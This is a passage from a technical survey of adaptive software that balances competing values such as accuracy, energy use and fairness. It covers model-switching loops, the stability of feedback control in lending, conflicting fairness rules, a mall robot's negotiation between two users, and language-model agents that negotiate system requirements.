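An adaptation loop can keep several models and choose among them instead of adjusting one. *HarmonE* (Bhatt, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop, built for traffic forecasts, that trades accuracy against energy use. It doesn't deal with fairness, but its mechanism would suit other values.

HarmonE has three models: a simple linear one, a support vector machine of moderate cost, and a neural network that is the most accurate and uses the most energy. At regular intervals the loop calculates a score for the model in use,

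S = β × accuracy + (1 − β) × (1 − energy use)

where energy use is a fraction of the highest level seen in training. It then smooths the score by averaging it with earlier ones. If the smoothed score falls below a minimum, the loop switches to the model with the best record among the others. Occasionally it picks one at random instead, in case an old record is misleading.

High energy use can also trigger a switch, but the threshold τ moves:

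new τ = old τ + δ × (reference level − current use)

Suppose the threshold is 0.60, the reference level is 0.40 and δ is 0.1. A period at 0.50 would lower the threshold to 0.59, and one at 0.30 would raise it to 0.61. The loop therefore allows a short peak after periods of low use but becomes stricter if high use continues. When traffic patterns change, it looks for a stored model trained on similar data and retrains only if it finds none.

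Bhatt and colleagues tested the loop on 14,500 readings from a Californian road sensor, to which they had added artificial changes in traffic. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in traffic that the forecasts account for:

| Approach | Energy | R² | Switches or retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model only | 12.1 mJ | 0.76 | None |
| Neural network, retrained on a schedule | 45.4 mJ | 0.91 | 4 |
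| Switching, no retraining | 24.3 mJ | 0.84 | 13 |
| HarmonE | 20.6 mJ | 0.86 | 12 |

HarmonE used less than half the energy of the retrained neural network and kept 95% of its R². Running the loop took 1.4% of the energy.

A lender could replace energy use with the approval gap, but its score would then be a weighted sum and would never select Q. The random choices would also be harder to defend. A poor traffic forecast for five minutes does little damage, while an applicant might lose a loan because the software was testing another model.

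### Loops for fairness, transparency and logging

Few loops handle fairness. The closest match, *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023), switches between models that estimate bail for people awaiting trial. For each new case, the loop picks a model to test and gives it copies of the case, one for each combination of gender and race. If the predicted bail varies little across the copies, the model passes. The loop counts passes and failures until it has enough evidence to rank the models, then puts the best one into use and starts a new round. Because the test doesn't depend on what the defendant later did, the loop can react quickly.

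Rankings from separate rounds fluctuated on data from Connecticut, so the loop kept changing models. Anisetti and colleagues added a memory that carries part of each model's count of passes into the next round. With a 10% memory, for example, a model with 110 passes would start the next round with 11.

| Memory | Average number of model changes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 25% | 16 |

The larger memory also made the loop slower to identify a better model. Raising memory from 5% to 25% increased the chosen models' shortfall by 49%, as measured by the rankings of a loop without memory.

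The loop can also replace a model mid-round if that model falls too far behind the best one. On average, 89% of these early replacements agreed with the ranking at the end of the round. Agreement was 81% with a low threshold for replacement and 92% with a high one, so waiting for stronger evidence prevented some mistakes. All these figures compare the loop's choices with its own rankings, so they don't measure how much fairer the bail estimates became.

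Anisetti and colleagues list several earlier methods that keep a model fair as data change, but these retrain or modify particular kinds of model. Other work is further from practical use. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (2021) uses an example to describe how each step of an adaptation loop could handle fairness requirements. *Fair-MPC* (2023) adds a fairness term to the function that an automatic controller minimises. With this term added, two simple simulated systems, one of them unstable without control, still settled at their targets.

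There seems to be no tested loop that adjusts the detail of explanations or the depth of logging in a system that makes decisions about people. Logging would need particular care because a loop that sets the approval gap wrongly for a week can correct later decisions, but it can't recover records that the agent never made. A cautious loop could record more after a warning sign, such as a rise in blocked letters, but should never record less than a fixed minimum.

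### Oscillation and delay

A loop that reacts too strongly can make the gap swing back and forth. Suppose the lender's gap is 11 points and the loop aims for five. Each week it measures the excess and changes the setting by enough to remove some or all of it. The result depends on how old the measurement is:

| Week | Removes all of this week's excess | Removes all of last week's excess | Removes a quarter of last week's excess |
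|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 5.4 |

In the middle column, the loop reaches its target in the first week but then corrects again because it is still using the old figure of 11. This briefly gives Group B the higher approval rate, and the cycle repeats forever. With the smaller correction, the loop takes longer to reach the target but settles there.

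In this simple model, a loop with measurements d weeks old settles only if the share it corrects each week is below

2 cos(πd / (2d + 1))

The limit is 1 for a delay of one week, which is why the middle column never settles, and 0.03 for a delay of 52 weeks. A loop that relied on repayments from one-year loans could therefore correct no more than 3% of the measured excess each week, which is too little to be much use. The lender would do better to have people review these outcomes once or twice a year.

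Chance variation is another reason for caution. With 500 applicants from each group, the weekly gap typically differs from the true gap by about three percentage points. A loop that fully corrected every apparent excess would keep changing the rules even when the true gap stayed the same. This is especially likely with limits. If Q's true gap is exactly at the limit of 0.12, about half of the weekly measurements will exceed it, and the loop could alternate between Q and R.

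Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. If each new week counts for 20% of a running average and the previous average for 80%, the typical error falls from three points to one. But after a sudden change, the average takes about three weeks to move halfway to the new level.

*Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) reports live tests of software that spreads an online advertiser's budget over time. One controller was so sensitive to errors that spending repeatedly rose above the plan and then collapsed. Another filtered out noise but reacted so late that its error was 173% higher than the existing controller's. A cautious controller spent too little at first and then followed the plan smoothly. A lender using a similarly cautious controller might accept the slow start, but its applicants would face a larger fairness gap in the meantime.

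The lender can prevent much of the switching by using two thresholds. It could move to a fairer setting when the smoothed gap exceeds five points and move back only when the gap falls below three. It could also keep each setting for at least a month.

Some effects build up slowly through feedback, as in the lending simulations by She and colleagues. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes similar feedback on platforms that recommend videos or products, where early attention brings creators more recommendations, which bring more attention. A single correction may not last, because the feedback continues.

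They therefore prefer to treat fairness as a weighted goal over a period of time instead of a strict limit on every recommendation. Enforcing fairness at each step may reduce users' engagement in the short run, but a wider range of creators may keep users satisfied in the long run. This argument is weaker for loans. A creator who gets little attention now may get more later, but a fairer average over the year doesn't help an applicant who needs a boiler this week.

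### Who may move the setting

Operators can easily make an adjustable model less fair as well as fairer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that someone could run their network at a biased setting in a region that regulates fairness. They suggest mixing the two sets of parameters to meet the local requirement. It would be safest to give the local office only the mixed parameters, because staff with both sets could return α to 0 in seconds.

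Han and colleagues also suggest that different people may need different settings, for instance because some have more at stake. In lending, this would be risky because a loan officer who could choose α for each applicant could try several values until the network approved a friend. The lender should fix one value before applications arrive, use it for everyone, and record it with each decision so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

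In HarmonE, the system's designer chooses the weight, the reference level and the rate at which the threshold moves, and the loop uses them. The lender could likewise let the loop change α by at most 0.05 a month and require the operator's approval for larger changes. Changing the five-point limit or the weight on fairness alters the company's priorities, so senior managers should make that decision and sign for it. A manager whose bonus depends on loan volume should not be able to make that decision alone.

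## Negotiating between people with different priorities

Managers who have to approve a setting may want different ones. Suppose the lender's finance manager and compliance officer must choose together among P, Q and R. The finance manager puts a weight of 0.2 on the gap in approval rates, and the compliance officer puts a weight of 0.6 on it. Each scores a setting as its accuracy minus the weight times the gap:

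| Setting | Accuracy | Gap | Finance manager's score | Compliance officer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.860 | 0.780 |
| Q | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.836 | 0.788 |
| R | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.840 | 0.820 |

Both people prefer R to Q, so they would gain nothing by choosing Q as a compromise, even though its accuracy and its gap both lie between those of P and R. That leaves them to choose between P and R. If they average their weights, they get 0.4, which selects R. A finance manager who expects this can claim a weight of 0, which lowers the average to 0.3 and selects P.

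The weight is a judgment about how much one group's losses should count relative to another's. People with different interests will disagree about what it should be, and in this example nobody has asked the applicants for their view.

### Fairness rules that collide

*On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* describes a similar dispute in an imaginary online supermarket during a pandemic. The shop starts with one fairness rule and gradually gets three more:

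- All shoppers should have equal access to items.
- Older shoppers have priority from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days. The supermarket adds this rule when long online queues make it hard for some people to get in.
- Nobody may buy more than 20 items per trip. This rule follows when stocks run low.
- The shop must sell health-related items without any restriction. The government demands this one.

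Each rule is reasonable, but they conflict. The priority hours breach equal access, but the supermarket can't drop that rule because it still protects everyone for the rest of the day. A shopper with 20 items in her basket who also needs a thermometer faces a conflict between the item limit and the government's rule. Some rules also reinforce each other. If people buy less per trip, the supermarket can serve more of them and may be able to shorten the priority hours.

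The paper represents each rule as a triple (s, p, r), where s is the stakeholders (whoever specified the rule and whoever it affects), p is the policy (a condition and an action), and r is the resources, or data, that the policy uses or changes. The priority rule has two possible versions, both of which apply to shoppers under 65 during the priority hours. One removes the chosen item from the basket and uses data about the shopper and the order. The other sends the shopper out of the online shop and uses only data about the shopper.

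An adaptation loop could use these triples to find conflicts. If it detects a breach of the government's rule, it looks up the resources that rule uses, finds that the priority rule also changes orders, and flags the breach as a possible deliberate effect of the priority rule. Overlapping stakeholders are another warning sign, since the priority rule affects some shoppers and the government's rule affects all of them. When the loop plans how to enforce the priority hours, it selects the version that sends people away, because this does not change orders.

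This last step is a mistake. A 40-year-old whom the shop turns away at 11 a.m. can't buy medicine, so the government's rule fails just as badly. The method doesn't detect this because it compares only the data that the rules use, not what happens to the shopper.

The triples would still be useful to the lender. One of its rules might send borderline rejections to a reviewer, and another might guarantee every applicant an answer within four hours. Both depend on the reviewers' time, so a list of resources would reveal the conflict before the typical wait reached nine hours. The list would also show whom to invite to the discussion, but not whose priorities should prevail. The paper leaves that decision to other techniques, and it doesn't test its method on a working system.

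It also raises several open problems. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of rules, since four rules form six pairs and 40 form 780. A 20-item limit may be fair during a shortage but become unfair to some groups, perhaps large families, if it stays in force. The shop also can't give older people priority without collecting everyone's age.

### A robot that negotiates for two users

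Suppose a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for help reaching the pharmacy. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) has the robot settle the matter by negotiating with itself, taking each user's side in turn. The robot negotiates only over soft preferences, and a legal duty or an emergency can override the result at any time.

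Users register through an app and give the robot an ethical profile, which ranks from 1 to 5 how strongly they think the robot should favour people in various circumstances. The ranks apply to everyone, so Bob's profile also covers how he thinks the robot should treat parents.

| Give precedence to people who | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| have a small child with them | 4 | 5 |
| are elderly | 2 | 4 |
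| are disabled | 2 | 3 |
| are in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| have a health condition | 5 | 3 |
| are anxious in crowds | 3 | 1 |

An offer consists of a user's goal and some of the conditions that are true of that user. A user's first offer discloses one condition, and each later offer adds one more. The robot then calculates, with the receiver's ranks only,

U = total rank of the sender's disclosed conditions − total rank of all the receiver's own conditions

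If U is above zero, the robot accepts the offer on the receiver's behalf, and the sender goes first. If U is not above zero but the receiver has more conditions than the sender has disclosed so far, the robot rejects the offer and the two swap roles. Otherwise the negotiation ends without agreement, and a built-in rule, such as first come, first served, determines who goes first.

The person who interrupts makes the first offer. Bob discloses that he is elderly, which Alice ranks at 2. Her own conditions, the child and the hurry, total 7, so the robot rejects the offer for her. Alice then discloses the child. Bob ranks that at 5 and his own age at 4, so the robot accepts for him and carries on to the bathroom.

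The result depends on which condition Alice discloses first, and Reichert and colleagues don't specify the order. If she starts with her hurry, Bob's profile gives it 3, against 4 for his own condition. Bob has no second condition to disclose, so the negotiation ends there, even though Alice's two conditions together would have scored 8 under his profile. First come, first served would still favour Alice, because the robot was already helping her. But if she had interrupted Bob instead, that rule would favour him, whereas disclosing the child first would have won her the robot.

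The researchers tested the method in simulation with ten fictional users. Each of the 45 possible pairs ran twice, with the roles reversed the second time, for a total of 90 cases. The researchers had worked out the right answer to each case by hand from the profiles. The robot matched all 90, and reversing the roles never changed who won. These results show that the program follows its rules, but not whether real users would find the outcomes fair, since none took part.

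A decision took about 1 second with 10 ranked circumstances, and 1.4–1.6 seconds with 100 circumstances that were all true of the user. Starting the software for the second user took about a second of this, so the negotiation itself is quick.

The method builds on an earlier one for two robots, each acting for its own user. In *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), pairs of real robots negotiated over a resource that both needed, such as an elevator. They agreed in more than 73% of the scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. About a quarter of the scenarios ended without agreement, so the choice of fallback rule matters nearly as much as the negotiation.

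Disclosing one condition at a time makes more sense with two robots, because each can keep some of its user's information from the other robot. A single robot holds both users' full data, so it protects privacy mainly by not telling either user about the other and by deleting the data afterwards.

### Added ranks, false claims and absent people

One strength of the acceptance rule is that it compares numbers only within one person's profile, so the robot doesn't have to determine whether Alice's 4 means the same as Bob's 4. The lender's managers faced that problem when they averaged their weights.

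Within a profile, however, the robot adds ranks as if they were quantities. Alice ranks health conditions highest, at 5, but someone with a health condition loses to someone who is both in a hurry and anxious in crowds, because those needs each count as 3, for a total of 6. Nothing in her ranking implies that two lesser needs outweigh the greatest one. Counting the top rank as 7 instead of 5 would reverse the result without changing her order of priorities. Adding also favours people who can list several overlapping conditions, such as being elderly and being disabled.

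The robot could avoid this by comparing only each person's most important condition, but it would then ignore a second serious need. Asking users about combinations of conditions would be more accurate, but even six conditions form 15 pairs, and few people would answer that many questions before asking for directions.

False claims are a more practical danger. Suppose Bob also claims, falsely, that he has a health condition and is in a hurry, and the robot discloses these two claims first. His second offer then scores 5 + 3 = 8 with Alice, which beats her 7, so he gets the robot. Reichert and colleagues assume that users generally cooperate and leave deliberate deception to future work, but they reduce the risk by checking some claims. For example, scanning a boarding pass can confirm that someone is about to miss a flight, and sensors may confirm other claims.

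Bob can also gain by ranking the elderly at 5 and everyone else at 1, without lying about his condition. Alice's two conditions then score 2 against his 5, so under his profile he will never yield to her. Reichert and colleagues point out that ranks apply to all users equally, so nobody can directly rank himself first. This offers little protection when people know their own circumstances before they fill in the form.

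The robot serves registered customers, so a visitor without the app has no profile and cannot negotiate. The method also handles only two users at a time. With three, the robot could run a separate negotiation for each pair, but the results may be circular, with Bob yielding to Alice, Alice to Carol and Carol to Bob. Reichert and colleagues mention another unsolved case, in which several newcomers agree on who should go first but the person already being served disagrees with all of them.

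The lender could use a similar method to decide whose borderline application the reviewer reads first. An applicant with a broken boiler might go ahead of one who wants a holiday, if she can show a repair quote. The method would be a poor way to decide who gets a loan, because each decision would depend on who else applied at the same time.

### Agents that each defend one quality

The robot negotiates with explicit numbers and a fixed procedure, as software agents traditionally have. Agents built on language models try to persuade each other instead. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, expect persuasion to help with many-sided problems that are hard to model mathematically, but consider the results less predictable and harder to analyse. Unpredictability does less harm at design time, when people can check the result before anyone depends on it.

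*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses five such agents to write a new system's requirements from a short project description. Each agent defends one priority: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (security and privacy) or responsibility (ethics and compliance). All five run on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, with different instructions.

Each agent first writes its own list of requirements. A coordinator program then picks out pairs with similar wording, and the language model sorts them into three classes:

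- redundant pairs, which ask for the same thing;
- resource-bound conflicts, in which two requirements compete for something limited, such as time or electricity;
- logical incompatibilities, in which the system can't be in both required states at once.

For each conflict, one agent makes a proposal, the others criticise it, and a moderator combines the results. They repeat this until the wording hardly changes, for at most three rounds.

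In an example about a self-driving car, the safety agent proposes allowing up to 500 milliseconds for combining and checking sensor readings. The efficiency agent sets the limit at 30 because the car has to update its plans ten times a second. In the second round, the safety agent proposes a fast check for 95% of cases and a thorough one when something looks wrong. The efficiency agent requires the fast check to cover at least 99% of cases and the thorough one not to delay planning. A weighted average of 500 and 30 milliseconds would have met neither agent's requirements, but in the third round they agree on a design that meets both, in which the car relies on the fast result while a thorough check runs.

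In tests on five projects, QUARE resolved 25% of the conflicts it detected, compared with 66.7% for MARE, an earlier system whose agents divide the work by task. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower rate to QUARE detecting 3.2 times as many conflicts. For every 100 conflicts that MARE found, it resolved about 67, while QUARE found 320 and resolved 80. QUARE therefore resolved slightly more conflicts, if the additional ones it detected were real. It settles the other 75% with priority weights, which are equal unless someone changes them, so the original dispute about weights returns for those conflicts.

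QUARE's final requirements covered 98.2% of the applicable clauses in safety and security standards, against 47.6% for MARE, as judged by a language model. Negotiation probably explains little of this difference, because QUARE has a later step that retrieves the standards and checks the requirements against them, and MARE does not.

Another language model scored the quality of the requirements from 1 to 5. Two people then scored a sample of 74 without knowing which system had produced them:

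| Criterion | Scored by | QUARE | MARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Language model | 4.97 | 3.95 |
| Verifiability | People | 4.27 | 4.00 |
| Feasibility | Language model | 4.97 | 3.73 |
| Feasibility | People | 4.30 | 4.27 |

The people also preferred QUARE, but by much smaller margins, and they saw almost no difference in feasibility. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model rewarded visible signs of precision, such as numerical limits and references to standards. They had to rebuild MARE from its published description because its code was not public, so the original might have done better or worse.

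### Deciding which arguments survive

If negotiation ends in a merged list of requirements, an engineer may not be able to find out why one demand was chosen over another. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, replaces QUARE's way of settling conflicts with formal argumentation, a theory Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Each proposal, criticism or revision becomes an argument, and the program records which arguments attack which. A criticism attacks the proposal it objects to, and a revision attacks both the proposal it replaces and the criticism it answers.

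An argument is acceptable if accepted arguments attack everything that attacks it. The program starts by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds those that they defend, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is called the grounded extension. The self-driving car produced six arguments:

| | Argument | Agent | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow 500 milliseconds | Safety | 2, 3 |
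| 2 | That is too slow, and the limit must be 30 | Efficiency | 3, 6 |
| 3 | Use a fast check and a thorough one | Safety | 4, 5 |
| 4 | The thorough check must not delay planning | Efficiency | 5 |
| 5 | Final design | Safety | None |
| 6 | Accept the final design | Efficiency | None |

No argument attacks 5 or 6, so the program accepts both, and they defeat 2, 3 and 4. Arguments 2 and 3 were the only ones attacking argument 1, the original demand for 500 milliseconds, so that demand becomes acceptable again, alongside the design that replaced it. A later step merges the two and keeps the old demand only as a record of where the design came from. The formal rules alone therefore don't guarantee a sensible list.

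Two arguments can also attack each other. Suppose the fast check needs more electricity than the sustainability agent allows. The grounded extension then contains neither demand, which leaves the decision to a person. ArgRE can instead use a preferred extension, a set of arguments that defends itself and that the program can't enlarge without losing this property. There may be several, one for each side of the dispute, and ArgRE can use priority weights to choose among them. If safety comes first, efficiency second and sustainability third, the chosen extension keeps the fast check and leaves out the power limit. A project that wants people to settle its hardest conflicts should use the grounded extension.

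ArgRE's requirements covered 84.7% of the applicable clauses, compared with 98.2% for the same system without argumentation. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the loss to stricter acceptance of proposals, since a rejected intermediate proposal may have been the only one that covered some clause. ArgRE also took about 140 seconds per project, compared with 55 without argumentation.

In return, engineers should get an explanation for every requirement, but on average the program could reconstruct the complete history of only 40.9% of requirements. In the self-driving project, where safety makes explanations most important, it could do so for 19%.

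Three people rated how well each system justified its decisions, again from 1 to 5. Over 21 requirements that both systems had accepted, ArgRE averaged 4.32 and the version without argumentation averaged 3.07. The comparison favoured ArgRE because the raters saw its diagrams and histories but only a plain list of requirements from the other version. It would have been fairer to also show them a transcript of that version's negotiation. Agreement between the raters was modest, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

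A more promising feature is that people can change the argument. If an expert rejects one of the attacks or a regulator adds a new demand, the program can recalculate the accepted set in under a second without rerunning the negotiation. The lender's compliance officer could use this to see which requirements depend on one disputed claim, such as that applicants won't wait nine hours.

That kind of human involvement matters because the five agents don't represent anyone. They reveal conflicts between qualities, but a single model playing a "responsibility" role can't establish what rejected applicants would accept.

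### Runtime negotiation and its record

For systems that must settle such conflicts while they run, Autili and colleagues set out a research agenda with ten questions in five areas:

- **Preferences.** How can a system update its account of what people want without letting them manipulate it or invading their privacy?
- **Uncertainty.** How should it represent preferences that are vague or only partly known, and explain decisions based on them?
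- **Conflicts.** How can it detect a conflict that appears only in use, as when a drone's usual route crosses a new community event?
- **Negotiation.** How can it include people who are affected but don't take part, and still decide in time?
- **Accountability.** What evidence would let an auditor trace a decision back to the preferences and circumstances behind it?

They want negotiation to handle values such as privacy and fairness without adding them into one total, since some values may have no common scale. The mall robot, which two of these researchers helped to design, doesn't meet this aim because it adds up ranks. They also regard the choice of procedure as an ethical one. Whoever decides who takes part, who speaks for the absent and what each side must disclose can influence the result before anyone makes an offer.

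The agenda offers no finished solution for representing people who are absent from the negotiation. The lender could pay a consumer organisation to speak for applicants and for people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The organisation might misjudge what these people want, but they would at least have a representative with no stake in the lender's profits.

Autili and colleagues want every change that a system makes for ethical reasons to come with a record of the preferences, constraints and circumstances that led to it. If the lender's managers settled on R, the record might look like this:

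| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preferences | Finance manager: weight of 0.2 on the gap, to limit losses. Compliance officer: weight of 0.6. Consumer organisation: narrowest gap available |
| Constraints | Legal duties in force on that date, and the company's own limit of five points |
| Circumstances | Test results for P, Q and R, and the current number of applicants with interrupted earnings |
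| Outcome | R, because P and Q exceed the company's limit |
| Approval | Names of the managers who signed, and the date of the next review |

Autili and colleagues do not list the last two rows, but without them an auditor could not tell who had made the decision or why the other options were rejected. The record also discourages exaggeration, because a finance manager who asked for a weight of 0.2 in March and 0 in June would have to explain what had changed.

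Such records conflict with the privacy protections in Reichert and colleagues' robot, which deletes the losing user's data when the negotiation ends and the winner's when the task is done. If Bob complains the next day, nobody can reconstruct why Alice went first. Keeping only the scores would let an auditor check the arithmetic but not the facts behind it, which is also the drawback of keeping only the lender's group totals.
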